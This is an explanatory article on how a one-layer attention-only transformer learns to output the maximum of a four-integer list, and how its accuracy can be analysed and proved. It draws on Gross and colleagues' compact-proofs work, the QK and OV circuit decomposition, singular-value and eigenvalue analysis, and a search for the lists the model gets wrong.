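# How a one-layer attention transformer finds the maximum of a list, and how its accuracy can be proved

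## The task and the model

Max-of-K is a test problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a trained neural network's weights what algorithm the network runs. The input is a list of K integers, and the correct output is the largest of them. The task is useful because a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) can learn it while being small enough for a person to follow the numbers from input to output and then try to prove how often the output is right.

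Most of the work uses lists of K = 4 integers from 0 to 63. For the list 17, 42, 5, 23, the answer is 42. The answer is the largest value, regardless of its position, so ties cause no ambiguity. For example, the maximum of 9, 9, 3, 9 is 9. Each integer enters the network as a single token, one of a fixed vocabulary of 64 symbols. Before training, the network has no information about the numerical order of these symbols, so it has to learn the whole ordering from examples. The last token of the list, 23 in the first example, is the query token, and the network gives its answer at that position.

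### How often a trivial rule is right

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and accuracy means the share of them that the model answers correctly. A blind guess is right one time in 64, or 1.6%. A constant answer can do better, because the maxima of random lists are mostly large. To count the lists whose maximum is exactly m, take all lists that use only values up to m and remove those that use only values up to m − 1:

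$$(m+1)^4 - m^4$$

For m = 0 this gives 1 list, for m = 31 it gives 125,055, and for m = 63 it gives 1,024,255. So a program that always prints 63 is right on about 6.1% of lists, and no other constant is right more often. The average maximum is 50.7, and only one list in sixteen has a maximum below 32.

Another rule that also compares no tokens is to repeat the query token. This is correct whenever none of the other three values is larger, which happens on 25.8% of lists. Accuracy much above a quarter therefore requires the network to move information from the earlier positions to the last one.

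Because of the same skew, overall accuracy barely reflects errors on lists with small maximums. Only 10,000 lists consist entirely of values from 0 to 9, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 99.94%.

### Where the problem came from

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts from around the start of 2023, included finding the maximum of two integers among its exercises for beginners. A worked solution followed on the forum LessWrong. The task became a subject of research in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 models on it and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the same year.

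Gross and colleagues chose such a small model because they wanted the simplest setting in which to test whether formal reasoning about a model's behaviour can take less computation than running the model on every input. Formal reasoning about software is laborious, and very few large programs have ever gone through it. Any such project, whatever its size, also takes a lot of work before it produces a first result. They chose K = 4 because it was the longest list length for which running the model on every input was still practical, which gave them an exact figure to compare with.

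In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Gross told Filan (2025) that the exhaustive run takes a minute or a minute and a half at K = 4, and that K = 20 would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. The second estimate is far too low. By the paper's count, K = 20 would need about 2¹⁴⁸ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers), around 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, an earlier and smaller OpenAI model.

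The problem is still used as an exercise. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, published the puzzle *Max of List* in April 2026, inviting readers to reverse-engineer two attention-only models trained to 100% accuracy. The easier model has one layer and takes the digits 0 to 9, one token each. The harder one has two layers and takes numbers up to 99 as separate tens and ones tokens, so it has to combine two tokens before it can compare numbers. The puzzle is part of the lab's monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which is modelled on earlier challenges by Callum McDougall.

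### Architecture

The vocabulary for describing such a network comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of transformers with at most two layers.

The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a row of 32 numbers learned for that token during training. It then adds a second row of 32 numbers that depends only on the token's position in the list. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that later parts of the network read from and add their results to.

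An attention head then moves information between positions. It computes an attention score, a single number, for each pairing of the query token with a token in the list. The softmax turns the four scores into positive attention weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3 give weights of about 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.87. A token whose score leads by a few points gets nearly all the weight. The head multiplies each position's residual stream by two further matrices, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at the query position.

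The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that converts the 32 numbers at the query position into 64 logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the value with the largest logit. For the list 17, 42, 5, 23, the answer is right if the logit of 42 exceeds the other 63. The logit margin is the logit of the true maximum minus the largest other logit, so a positive margin means the answer is right.

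In symbols, let **x** be the list written as a 4 × 64 matrix, in which each row has a 1 in the column of its token and 0 elsewhere. Gross and colleagues write the model as four equations:

$$h^{(0)} = \mathbf{x}E + P$$

$$\alpha = h^{(0)} Q K^T h^{(0)T} / \sqrt{d}$$

$$h^{(1)} = \sigma^*(\alpha)\, h^{(0)} V O + h^{(0)}$$

$$\ell = h^{(1)}_{\text{last}}\, U$$

The model has width d = 32. E (64 × 32) holds the token embeddings, P (4 × 32) holds the position embeddings, and U (32 × 64) is the unembedding matrix. The head's query, key, value and output matrices, Q, K, V and O, are each 32 × 32. The matrix α contains the attention scores, and ℓ contains the logits. The star in the softmax σ* denotes a mask that stops each position from attending to later ones. The mask doesn't affect the output here, because the model uses only the result at the last of the four positions, which has no later positions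 to mask.

The seven matrices contain 8,320 trained numbers in total. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the model has no biases (constants added at each step), no layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual stream) and no MLP (the block of non-linear units that normally follows the attention heads). Elhage and colleagues, who made the same cuts, regard the first two as cosmetic because a model without biases can imitate one that has them by reserving a dimension that always equals one, and layer normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. They describe dropping the MLP as a drastic change, which they made partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. The absence of this component, which researchers find the hardest to understand, is part of why the Max-of-K model is easy to interpret.

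### Training

For each model, Gross and colleagues generated 384,000 lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists, picking every value uniformly at random. They trained the model with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.001 and the default weight decay of 0.01. They made one pass through the data in batches of 128, for a total of 3,000 steps. A run takes less than an hour on a single ordinary processor.

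They repeated this with 151 random seeds. Average accuracy over the full set of lists was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 across models. Memorisation is not a plausible explanation for this accuracy, because the models had seen only a small fraction of the lists in training, and 8,320 parameters leave little room to store millions of answers.

An average accuracy of 0.9992 still means about 13,000 wrong answers per model. The spread between models is wider than the average shortfall from a perfect score, and no model can score above 1, so a minority of weaker models presumably makes a large share of the errors.

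### Three paths and five matrices

The four equations say what the model computes, but Q or V taken alone means little to a human reader, because each acts on 32 numbers that have no individual interpretation. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by multiplying out the product, so that the model becomes a sum of paths that each begin at tokens and end at logits. For the Max-of-K model, substituting the first three equations into the fourth gives

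$$\ell = \sigma^*\!\left(\frac{(x_qE+P_q)\,QK^T(\mathbf{x}E+P)^T}{\sqrt d}\right)(\mathbf{x}E+P)\,VOU \;+\; (x_qE+P_q)\,U$$

where the subscript q marks the row of the query position. The expression inside the softmax is the QK circuit, which gives the attention score for each pair of query token and attended token. The factor (**x**E + P)VOU is the OV circuit, which gives the effect of an attended token on the logits. The last term is the direct path, the contribution that the query token makes through the skip connection, bypassing the head. The direct path depends on the query token and on nothing else in the list, so on its own it could hardly do better than the 25.8% rule.

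Each path still mixes two kinds of information, which token is present and where it stands. Gross and colleagues separate them by taking the average of the four position embeddings, adding it to every token embedding, and subtracting it from every position embedding. Call the results Ē (token plus average position) and P̂ (what is peculiar to each position). On the query side no such division is necessary. The query token always stands last, so its position embedding is a constant that they can add to each token embedding in full, which gives E_q. Five matrices come out:

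| Matrix | Product | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E_q Q Kᵀ Ēᵀ | 64 × 64 | attention score from a query token to an attended token, before division by √d |
| EQKP | E_q Q Kᵀ P̂ᵀ | 64 × 4 | correction to that score for the attended position |
| EVOU | Ē V O U | 64 × 64 | effect of an attended token on each logit |
| PVOU | P̂ V O U | 4 × 64 | correction to that effect for the attended position |
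| EU | E_q U | 64 × 64 | effect of the query token on each logit through the direct path |

With these tables anyone can run the model by lookup. In the list 17, 42, 5, 23, number the positions from 0. The attention score from the query token 23 to the token 42 is

$$\frac{\text{EQKE}[23,42] + \text{EQKP}[23,1]}{\sqrt{32}}$$

Three more lookups of the same kind give the scores for 17, 5 and 23 itself, and the softmax turns the four scores into weights a₀ to a₃. Writing t₀ to t₃ for the four tokens, the logit of any candidate answer v is then

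$$\ell_v = \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i\,\big(\text{EVOU}[t_i, v] + \text{PVOU}[i, v]\big) + \text{EU}[23, v]$$

This is the same model, with no approximation anywhere. Apart from the softmax, every operation in the four equations is a matrix multiplication or an addition, and these can be regrouped freely. The regrouping never crosses the softmax: inside it, two terms add up to the same score as before, and outside it, the terms add up to the same logits. The shift of the average position embedding cancels too, because every position holds exactly one token, so the average goes in once and comes out once. (In floating-point arithmetic the two versions can differ by rounding error.)

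The five tables hold 12,800 entries but are computed from only 8,320 trained numbers, so the entries are not independent of one another. Each 64 × 64 table has rank at most 32 because all its entries are computed through a vector of width 32.

This split reproduces the model's logits exactly, but it is not the only one that does. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) gives another for the same architecture with K = 10, on lists without repeated values. It leaves the position embeddings whole, so the average position stays in the position tables instead of being added to the attended-token tables. The query position's effect on the logits is a separate constant term, PU.

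Averaging changes the size of the individual entries, which matters when judging a table by eye. It removes from EQKP and PVOU whatever the four positions have in common, so small entries there mean that the positions hardly differ, though the position embeddings may still contribute. Gross and colleagues chose the averaged form because a proof that has to bound the token part and the position part separately gives a tighter bound when the position part varies little.

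## Reading the algorithm from the weights

Anyone who has the trained weights can compute the five tables in a few lines of code. To interpret them, Gross and colleagues plotted the tables of one model, the one with random seed 123, and looked for patterns by eye. They then expressed each pattern as a number and computed it for all 151 models, so most of the numbers below include a standard deviation across models.

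The algorithm is to attend to the largest token, then copy it. A one-head network could instead always spread its attention evenly over the four tokens and have each token strongly lower the logits of all answers smaller than itself. In the list 17, 42, 5, 23, the token 42 would rule out every answer from 0 to 41, and a slight general preference for smaller answers would select 42 from the remaining 22. A network wide enough to store these effects for every token would return the maximum without comparing attention scores. EQKE would then be flat, and each row of EVOU would look like a step, low on the left and high on the right. Since both methods can give correct answers, we have to examine a model's weights to tell which one it uses.

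### Scores that rise with the attended token

A heat map of EQKE has a row for each query token and a column for each attended token. In the seed 123 model, the colour changes steadily from left to right and hardly changes from top to bottom. The attention score therefore rises with the value of the attended token and depends little on the query token, which is the last token in the list. This suits the task, since 42 is larger than 41 whatever the query token is.

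The map also has faint lighter and darker bands across it. Gross and colleagues interpreted these to mean that some query tokens focus the head on large values better than others.

Only the contrast within a row affects attention, so a band where the whole row is brighter does not mean more attention. The softmax divides by the total over the list, which cancels any constant added to every score in the row. For example, adding 100 to all 64 entries in the row for query token 5 would not change the attention weights for any list ending in 5. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with their language models. QK entries were not comparable between query tokens, and they saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

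### One pattern in 4,096 entries

A plot shows a tendency without measuring it. For the measurement, Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix M as a sum of simpler ones:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each term is a multiplication table. For EQKE, the vector u₁ has one number for each query token, and v₁ has one for each attended token. The entry in row i and column j of the first table is σ₁ times the i-th number of u₁ times the j-th number of v₁. All the u and v vectors have length one, so the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on determine the sizes of the tables, which the decomposition lists from largest to smallest. If σ₁ is far larger than the rest, the whole matrix is close to a single multiplication table, also called a rank-one matrix.

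EQKE is very close to rank one. Across the 151 models, Gross and colleagues found a first singular value of about 7800 ± 380 and a second of about 13 ± 3. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. EQKE has at most 32 non-zero singular values, so the first component accounts for more than 99.99% of that sum even if the rest are all as large as the second.

The two vectors of this first component match the pattern in the heat map. The query-side vector is nearly constant, with entries of about 0.1243 ± 0.0003. In a vector of length one with 64 equal entries, each entry would be 1/8, or 0.125. The key-side vector, which belongs to the attended tokens, increases from token 0 to token 63. Each time the attended token goes up by one, the attention score (after division by √32) rises by an average of 1.236 ± 0.056, which is called the score slope.

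The slope and the singular value are separate measurements of nearly the same thing, so they should agree. Suppose the key-side vector were exactly a straight line centred on zero. Its entry for token j would be proportional to j − 31.5. The squares of those differences add up to 21,840, so a vector of length one rises by 1/√21,840, or about 0.0068, at each step. The slope would then be

$$\frac{7800 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{21840}}}{\sqrt{32}} \approx 1.17$$

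This is about 5% below the measured value. A vector that is slightly steeper near its ends than in the middle would account for the difference, because the average rise per step depends only on the first and last entries. This is consistent with Gross and colleagues' description of the vector as nearly linear. The estimate depends more on the assumption that the line is centred on zero. A line of the same length that started at zero for token 0 would have a slope of only 0.59, so the trained scores must be close to centred. That makes sense, because a constant offset would not affect the attention weights.

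The query-side vector also explains the bands. If its 64 entries average 0.1243, setting them all to that value would give a length slightly below one. For the length to be one, they have to vary by about 0.013, roughly a tenth of their average. Each query token's entry multiplies its whole row, so the score slope should also vary by about a tenth from one query token to another, from around 1.1 to around 1.35. In the seed 123 model, Gross and colleagues measured a score difference of 1.22 ± 0.13 per unit of distance between tokens, a spread of about the expected size. "Independent of the query token" is therefore a good approximation, although the sharpness of the attention varies somewhat with the query token.

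### From a linear score to exponential attention

If one token's score is higher than another's by 1.236, the softmax makes its attention weight larger by a factor of

$$e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$$

Each further step multiplies the weight by 3.44 again, so a score that grows along a straight line gives attention that grows exponentially.

Take the list [17, 41, 42, 5], where the query token is 5. Relative to 42, the token 41 has a score of −1.236, the token 17 has −30.9 and the token 5 has −45.7. Ignoring the small position terms, the attention weight of 42 is

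$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.236} + e^{-30.9} + e^{-45.7}} \approx \frac{1}{1.29} \approx 0.77$$

Nearly all of the remaining 23% goes to 41. Token 17 gets less than one part in ten trillion, and the query token gets even less, although the head attends from its position.

A gap of one between the maximum and the runner-up is the hardest case for a head like this, and attention sharpens quickly as the gap grows. The table assumes a score slope of 1.236, a maximum and a runner-up that each occur once, and two other values far below them.

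| Gap | Attention to the maximum, relative to the runner-up | Share of attention on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 times | 77.5% |
| 2 | 12 times | 92.2% |
| 3 | 41 times | 97.6% |
| 4 | 140 times | 99.3% |
| 5 | 480 times | 99.8% |

Because the score is linear, these shares depend only on the differences between the values, so [27, 51, 52, 15] gives the same shares as [17, 41, 42, 5]. If the scores flattened out towards 63, the head would be least able to distinguish values in the range where most maxima lie.

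Repeated values change how attention is divided. With one 42 and three 41s, the 42 gets 53% of the attention and the 41s together get 47%. The maximum gets more than half the attention in such a list only if the score slope is above the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The average slope is slightly above this threshold, and for query tokens at the lower end of the range estimated above, the slope is very close to it.

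### What the head copies

Each row of EVOU corresponds to an attended token and each column to a possible answer. If all the attention went to one token, the head's contribution to the logits would be that token's row, apart from the small position correction. So "the head copies token t" means that the largest entry in row t is the one on the diagonal.

In the seed 123 model, this holds for every token above 5. Across all models, Gross and colleagues found that it holds for tokens above 6.6 ± 1.2. The off-diagonal entries are on average 21.68 ± 0.83 below the diagonal entry in their row. The exceptions are all at the bottom of the range, where they reduce accuracy very little because only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, or 0.014% of the total, consist entirely of values from 0 to 6.

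The list [17, 41, 42, 5] shows how the two tables work together. The head's output is 77% of the row for 42 plus 23% of the row for 41. If every off-diagonal entry were exactly 21.7 below the diagonal, the logit of 42 would beat the logit of 41 by

$$(0.775 - 0.225) \times 21.7 \approx 11.9$$

An idealised model with a score slope of 1.236 and perfectly even rows would answer every list correctly, even the list with three 41s, where its logit margin would be about 1.5. The trained models have an average accuracy of 0.9992, so their errors must come from how they differ from the idealised model.

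One such difference is that the rows are uneven, and an average of 21.7 doesn't show how close the next-largest entry is to the diagonal one. In the seed 123 model, the diagonal entry in the maximum's row exceeds the next-largest entry by at least about 7 for about 96% of lists. The gap between a row's largest and smallest entries averages 43. This gap limits how much a smaller token can distort the output, because its row can favour a wrong answer over the right one by at most about 43, multiplied by the token's share of the attention.

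Gross and colleagues compared the worst effect a smaller token can have with the maximum's lead, at different gaps between the two tokens. A token one below the maximum gets about a third of the attention that the maximum gets, so its worst effect is around 13, compared with a lead of 7. At a gap of 3 the worst effect falls to 1.1, and at a gap of 4 to 0.3. Once the gap is that large, the output is essentially the row of the maximum. At a gap of 1, the individual entries of both rows decide the answer, and this is where the model can go wrong on larger values.

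### Sixty-four tokens through 32 dimensions

EVOU has rank at most 32, so it cannot be the simplest copying table, a rank-64 matrix with the same positive number all along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

Each entry of EVOU is the dot product of the vector the head writes when it attends to token t with the unembedding column for answer v. Both vectors are 32-dimensional. To copy t, the head only needs to write a vector that has a larger dot product with the column for t than with any other column.

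Suppose each token's written vector is the same as its unembedding column, and all these vectors have length one. A vector's dot product with itself is then 1, and its dot product with any vector that points in a different direction is smaller. The right answer therefore has the largest dot product for any choice of 64 different directions, even 64 evenly spaced points on a circle, which takes only two dimensions. But neighbouring points on the circle have a dot product of 0.995, so the right answer would lead by only half a percent, and a small disturbance could reverse the order.

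Extra dimensions make the lead larger. With 32 dimensions, each axis can represent two tokens, one in the positive direction and one in the negative. This gives 64 unit vectors, and the dot product of any two different ones is either 0 or −1, so no token raises the logit of another. A width of 32 is therefore enough, in principle, to copy 64 tokens without interference.

This construction shows that low-rank copying is possible, but it is not evidence that the trained models copy this way. Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream's dimensions to bandwidth that different parts of a network have to share. Here the 32 dimensions hold both the query token's embedding and the vector that the head adds. Comparing tokens seems to use very little of this space, because a matrix close to rank one depends on essentially a single direction of the embedding, the one along which size increases.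 Telling 64 tokens apart with a good margin takes many more directions.

How the trained vectors are arranged is still unclear from the analysis by Gross and colleagues. They had no cheap way to bound the behaviour of EVOU without multiplying out the matrices, and they attributed this partly to not understanding how it copies at low rank. They suspected that a cheaper check would need an algorithm for convex hulls. (The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. An answer can have the largest logit for some input vector only if its unembedding column is a corner of the hull of all 64 columns.)

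So we understand the EQKE circuit better than the EVOU circuit. A short description can replace EQKE's 4,096 entries with very little loss, because the score hardly depends on the query token and rises along a line with slope 1.236. For EVOU, we can establish that "the diagonal wins" by checking the rows, but this doesn't explain how the weights produce that pattern.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

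Checking every row is easy with 64 tokens. In the language models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens and a single OV table had about 2.5 billion entries, so they wanted one number that would indicate whether a head copies. They used eigenvalues. A vector w is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if

$$Mw = \lambda w$$

For an OV table, w is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. A table that copies should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix tends to have as many negative ones as positive ones, and many complex ones. This can be summarized by the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 when all of them are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. Elhage and colleagues judged from the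 eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model were significantly copying, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables directly.

They regarded positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. A table for two tokens is enough to show why:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit and raises the other's. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a large positive diagonal entry can offset a negative one.

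The eigenvalue test can also miss a table that copies correctly, if copying only requires the right logit to be the largest. For example, a 64 × 64 table with 0 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else copies every token correctly. But it has 63 eigenvalues of 1 and one of −63, which sum to zero, so the summary gives the same value as for a random matrix. This can happen because adding a constant to every entry in a row changes the eigenvalues but not which logit is largest. For Max-of-K, checking the rows directly is the better test, since it measures exactly what the task requires and takes almost no compute at this size.

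### Position and the direct path

The two-step account leaves out EQKP, PVOU and EU, which is acceptable only if they make little difference.

EQKP is the position correction to the attention score. Gross and colleagues found that its entries have an average size of 0.31 ± 0.18 after division by √32, about a quarter of the score slope. In [17, 41, 42, 5], if the position of 41 adds 0.31 to its score and the position of 42 subtracts 0.31, the gap between their scores falls from 1.24 to 0.62, and the share of attention on 42 falls from 77% to 65%. If the signs are reversed, the share rises to about 86%. A typical position correction therefore shifts attention noticeably between tokens that differ by 1, but it does not change which token scores higher.

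As a direct check, Gross and colleagues set EQKP to zero and measured the accuracy again, a procedure called zero ablation. Average accuracy went from 0.9992 ± 0.0015 to 0.9993 ± 0.0011. The increase is too small to mean much, but accuracy clearly did not fall, so the head doesn't rely on the order of the list to find the maximum. Zero is a fair replacement value here, although researchers often object to zero ablation because the network may never produce a value of zero. They had already subtracted the average position embedding, so setting EQKP to zero amounts to giving every position the average correction.

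The average would scarcely move, however, if the position terms mattered only for lists of small values.

PVOU and EU are treated as minor mainly because their entries are small. Gross and colleagues judged PVOU negligible, like EQKP. The entries of EU, the direct path, have an average magnitude of 2.54 ± 0.20, while the diagonal entries of EVOU exceed the other entries by 21.7 on average. EU matters a little more than PVOU, and unlike the head's output, it doesn't shrink when attention is divided.

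The heat map of EU has a faint pattern, mostly of vertical bands, which means that the direct path raises the logits of large answers whatever the query token is. This fits the training data, in which most maxima are large. A weak diagonal shows that the path also slightly raises the logit of the query token itself. These effects are weak forms of the two trivial rules, always giving the same large answer and repeating the query token, and they are small enough for the head's output to outweigh them in nearly all cases.

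### A plot that leaves out the positions

Leaving out the position embeddings can hide the pattern in the QK circuit, even though position has only a weak influence. The early worked solution to Nanda's exercise on LessWrong gives an example from a very similar model, with one layer, one head, a width of 32 and integers from 0 to 63, using lists of two. A plot of the QK circuit computed from the token embeddings alone had no interpretable pattern. With the position embeddings added on both sides, the same plot showed higher scores for larger tokens.

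The likely reason becomes visible when one multiplies out the attention score. Write W for QKᵀ, E[q] and E[t] for the embeddings of the query token and the attended token, and P_q and P_i for their position embeddings. Before the division by √d, the score is

$$E[q]\,W E[t]^T + E[q]\,W P_i^T + P_q W E[t]^T + P_q W P_i^T$$

A plot made from token embeddings alone shows only the first term. The third term, P_q W E[t]ᵀ, depends on the attended token but not on the query token, which is the kind of score Max-of-K requires. P_q is the same for every list, so training can store a fixed preference for large tokens in it. In that case, a plot that leaves out P_q misses most of the pattern.

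EQKE avoids this problem because it includes P_q in full. The query token's position embedding may therefore be essential to the model, even though the small entries of EQKP show that the attended token's position makes little difference.

### Tokens compete for attention

The QK table shows how high a score one token gives another, and the OV table shows how the attended token changes the logits. A token's effect also depends on what else is in the list, because the attention weights have to add up to one. Reading the two tables one after the other misses this dependence. Elhage and colleagues used roughly that method to read their one-layer language models as collections of three-token patterns, each made up of an earlier token, the current token and the output that becomes more or less likely.

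The token 41 gets practically all the attention in the list [17, 41, 12, 5], 23% in [17, 41, 42, 5], and less than one part in ten billion in [17, 41, 60, 5]. All three lists end in 5, and the entries EQKE[5, 41] and EVOU[41, 41] are the same in each, yet the contribution of 41 to the logits ranges from nearly all of the attention head's output to almost none of it.

Elhage and colleagues noted this dependence and offered a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately. If we run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and the OV table describes that function completely. This is correct for any one list, but the frozen weights become invalid if the list changes, for example when 60 replaces 42.

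In a larger model with many kinds of token, a token with a blank OV row can still affect the output. If its attention score is high, it takes attention away from the other tokens and so weakens their contributions. This is its only effect, and no single row of either table shows it, so a reader who looks at the OV table can wrongly conclude that the token does nothing.

Max-of-K is a favourable case because all the attention scores lie close to one line, so one can predict from a list's values which token will get the most attention, without checking every combination. When the maximum is well above the other values, one can read the answer from a single row of EVOU. If it is only 1 above the next largest value, the output is a softmax-weighted blend of rows, and one has to calculate that blend to know which logit is largest.

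## Finding the lists the model gets wrong

The average model answers about 13,000 lists wrongly, and the score slope suggests where to look for them. Take a list with one copy of the maximum, c copies of the runner-up, and no other value close enough to draw attention. If the gap is g and the score slope is s, each copy of the runner-up gets e^(−sg) times as much attention as the maximum. The maximum's share of the attention is therefore

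$$a = \frac{1}{1 + c\,e^{-sg}}$$

Suppose the head copies both values equally well, so that the diagonal entry in each of their EVOU rows exceeds every other entry by the same amount D. Attention to the maximum then raises its logit above the runner-up's by aD, while attention to the runner-up works against it by (1 − a)D. The logit margin is

$$aD - (1-a)D = (2a-1)\,D$$

The maximum wins if it gets more than half the attention. That requires c·e^(−sg) to be below 1, or

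$$g > \frac{\ln c}{s}$$

If the runner-up appears only once, ln(1) = 0, so the maximum wins for any gap and any positive slope. Each further copy raises the threshold. The table uses the average slope of 1.236, a gap of one and D = 21.7.

| Copies of the runner-up | Attention on the maximum | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 11.9 |
| 2 | 63% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 46% | −1.6 |

These numbers are calculated from averages over 151 models, not measured on particular lists. The last row needs a list of at least five values, which is too long for the four-token model. Gross and colleagues trained separate models for longer lists, and those may have learned a different slope.

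### What can reverse a small margin

Three copies of the runner-up are the worst case at K = 4, and a margin of 1.5 is small enough for the minor parts of the model to matter. The entries of the direct path have an average size of about 2.5, but only the difference between the maximum's entry and the runner-up's entry in the query token's row affects the margin. Entries for neighbouring answers may well be similar, which would make this difference smaller than 2.5. The direct path also slightly favours the query token, so [41, 41, 41, 42] should be a little safer than [42, 41, 41, 41].

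The position corrections are a likelier cause of errors. Against three runner-ups, the average slope is only 0.14 above the ln(3) required for the maximum to get half the attention. For each query token, the four corrections in EQKP add up to zero because Gross and colleagues subtracted the average position embedding. If each correction has the average size of 0.31, the negative ones add up to −0.62, so at least one position has a correction of about −0.2 or lower. A maximum at that position has an average lead of 0.96 or less over the runner-ups and gets at most 47% of the attention. So a model with average values throughout would put less than half its attention on the maximum for at least one ordering of three 41s and a 42.

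Uneven copying can make even a single runner-up win. Let x be the amount by which the maximum's EVOU row favours the maximum over the runner-up, and let y be the amount by which the runner-up's row favours the runner-up over the maximum. Leaving out position and the direct path, the maximum's logit is higher than the runner-up's if ax > (1 − a)y, which gives

$$g > \frac{\ln c + \ln(y/x)}{s}$$

A runner-up whose row is three times as strong has the same effect as three runners-up with equal rows. At a gap of one and a slope of 1.236, a single copy of the runner-up is enough to beat the maximum if y is more than 3.44 times x.

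Ratios close to that are plausible. In the seed 123 model, the diagonal entry of the maximum's row leads the next-largest entry by at least about 7 for 96% of lists, which means that the lead can be as low as 7 on many of them. If that next-largest entry belongs to the runner-up, and the runner-up's own row has the average lead of 21.7, the ratio is 3.1 and the maximum wins by only

$$0.775 \times 7 - 0.225 \times 21.7 \approx 0.5$$

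The wrong answer can be a number other than the runner-up, even one that isn't in the list. If the rows for 42 and 41 both have a fairly large entry for 57, the blend of the two rows can have a larger entry for 57 than for 42 or 41.

### Lists of small values

The model fails on lists whose maximum is below about 7 for a different reason. The head may attend to the maximum but fail to copy it. In [3, 3, 3, 3], all the attention is on a 3, whatever the slope. If row 3 favours another answer, only the direct path and the position terms could correct the mistake, and the direct path tends to favour large answers.

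The same faulty rows cause no errors in lists with a large maximum, such as [4, 60, 2, 5], because the head hardly attends to the small tokens.

The rows are probably faulty because the model had little training on them. Of the 384,000 training lists, only about 55 would have had a maximum of 6 or less. A large token is the correct answer thousands of times during training, while most training runs never include [0, 0, 0, 0], the only list whose maximum is 0.

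### How rare each type is

Close values are common. Of the (m + 1)⁴ − m⁴ lists with maximum m, those that do not contain m − 1 number m⁴ − (m − 1)⁴. Subtracting gives the number of lists with a gap of exactly one:

$$(m+1)^4 - 2m^4 + (m-1)^4 = 12m^2 + 2$$

There are 1,024,254 such lists across all maxima from 1 to 63, or 6.1% of the total. Some of the shorter accuracy proofs don't cover lists like these. Lists with repeated runners-up are much rarer.

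| Type of list | Number | Share of all lists | Expected number in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of one, one maximum, one runner-up | 976,500 | 5.8% | 22,350 |
| Gap of one, one maximum, two runner-ups | 23,436 | 0.14% | 536 |
| Gap of one, one maximum, three runner-ups | 252 | 0.0015% | 6 |
| Maximum of 6 or less | 2,401 | 0.014% | 55 |

The last two types overlap in 24 lists, so together they contain 2,629. A model that got all of these wrong and every other list right would have an accuracy of 99.984%, which is higher than the actual average of 99.92%. Random testing would also give little sign of the problem. A sample of 10,000 lists would contain, on average, about one or two with a maximum of 6 or less, and most such samples would contain no list with three runner-ups.

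These two types of list can't explain most of the errors. Even if the average model failed on all 2,629 of them, that would account for only about a fifth of its 13,000 wrong answers. The rest are most plausibly among the million or so lists with a gap of one and one or two runner-ups, where uneven rows can decide the answer. An error rate of about 1% on those lists would account for them. A typical model may make far fewer errors, since a few weak models probably raise the average.

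### A search by logit margin

For lists longer than four values, running the model on every input soon becomes impossible, and the failure condition helps to narrow the search. The recipe is easiest to follow at K = 4, where a full run can check the result:

1. List all pairs of values that differ by at most 3. There are 186 of them. Each pair can fill the four positions in 14 ways that use both values, which gives 2,604 lists with every combination of maximum, gap and number of copies.
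2. Add the 2,401 lists that contain only values from 0 to 6.
3. Compute the logit margin of each list from the five tables and sort the lists from the lowest margin to the highest.
4. Take the lists with the lowest margins, replace one of their tokens with each smaller value in turn, and compute the margins again.

The first two steps produce fewer than 5,000 lists, about 0.03% of the total. The fourth step covers lists such as [42, 41, 40, 41], where a third value also receives some of the attention.

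For the third step, Gross and colleagues give a formula that works directly on logit differences. For each wrong answer, it adds up how much more the direct path and the attention-weighted rows contribute to that answer's logit than to the maximum's. The largest of these 63 sums is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so the model is right if that largest sum is negative.

Sorting the lists by margin shows both the errors and the lists the model barely gets right. If the lists with margins just above zero nearly all have three runner-ups, the slope is probably too shallow. If they share a maximum, the EVOU row of that token is the first thing to examine. One can also recompute the lowest margins with EQKP or EU set to zero. An error that disappears when EQKP is zero depends on the order of the list, and one that disappears when EU is zero depends on the direct path.

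With 20 values per list, two numbers can fill the positions in more than a million ways, so trying every order for all 2,016 pairs is no longer practical. A search that ignores order, except for which of the two values is the query token, has only 76,608 cases, but it would miss errors that depend on position. More generally, a search can't show that the lists it skipped are right.

### Errors on close values in another model

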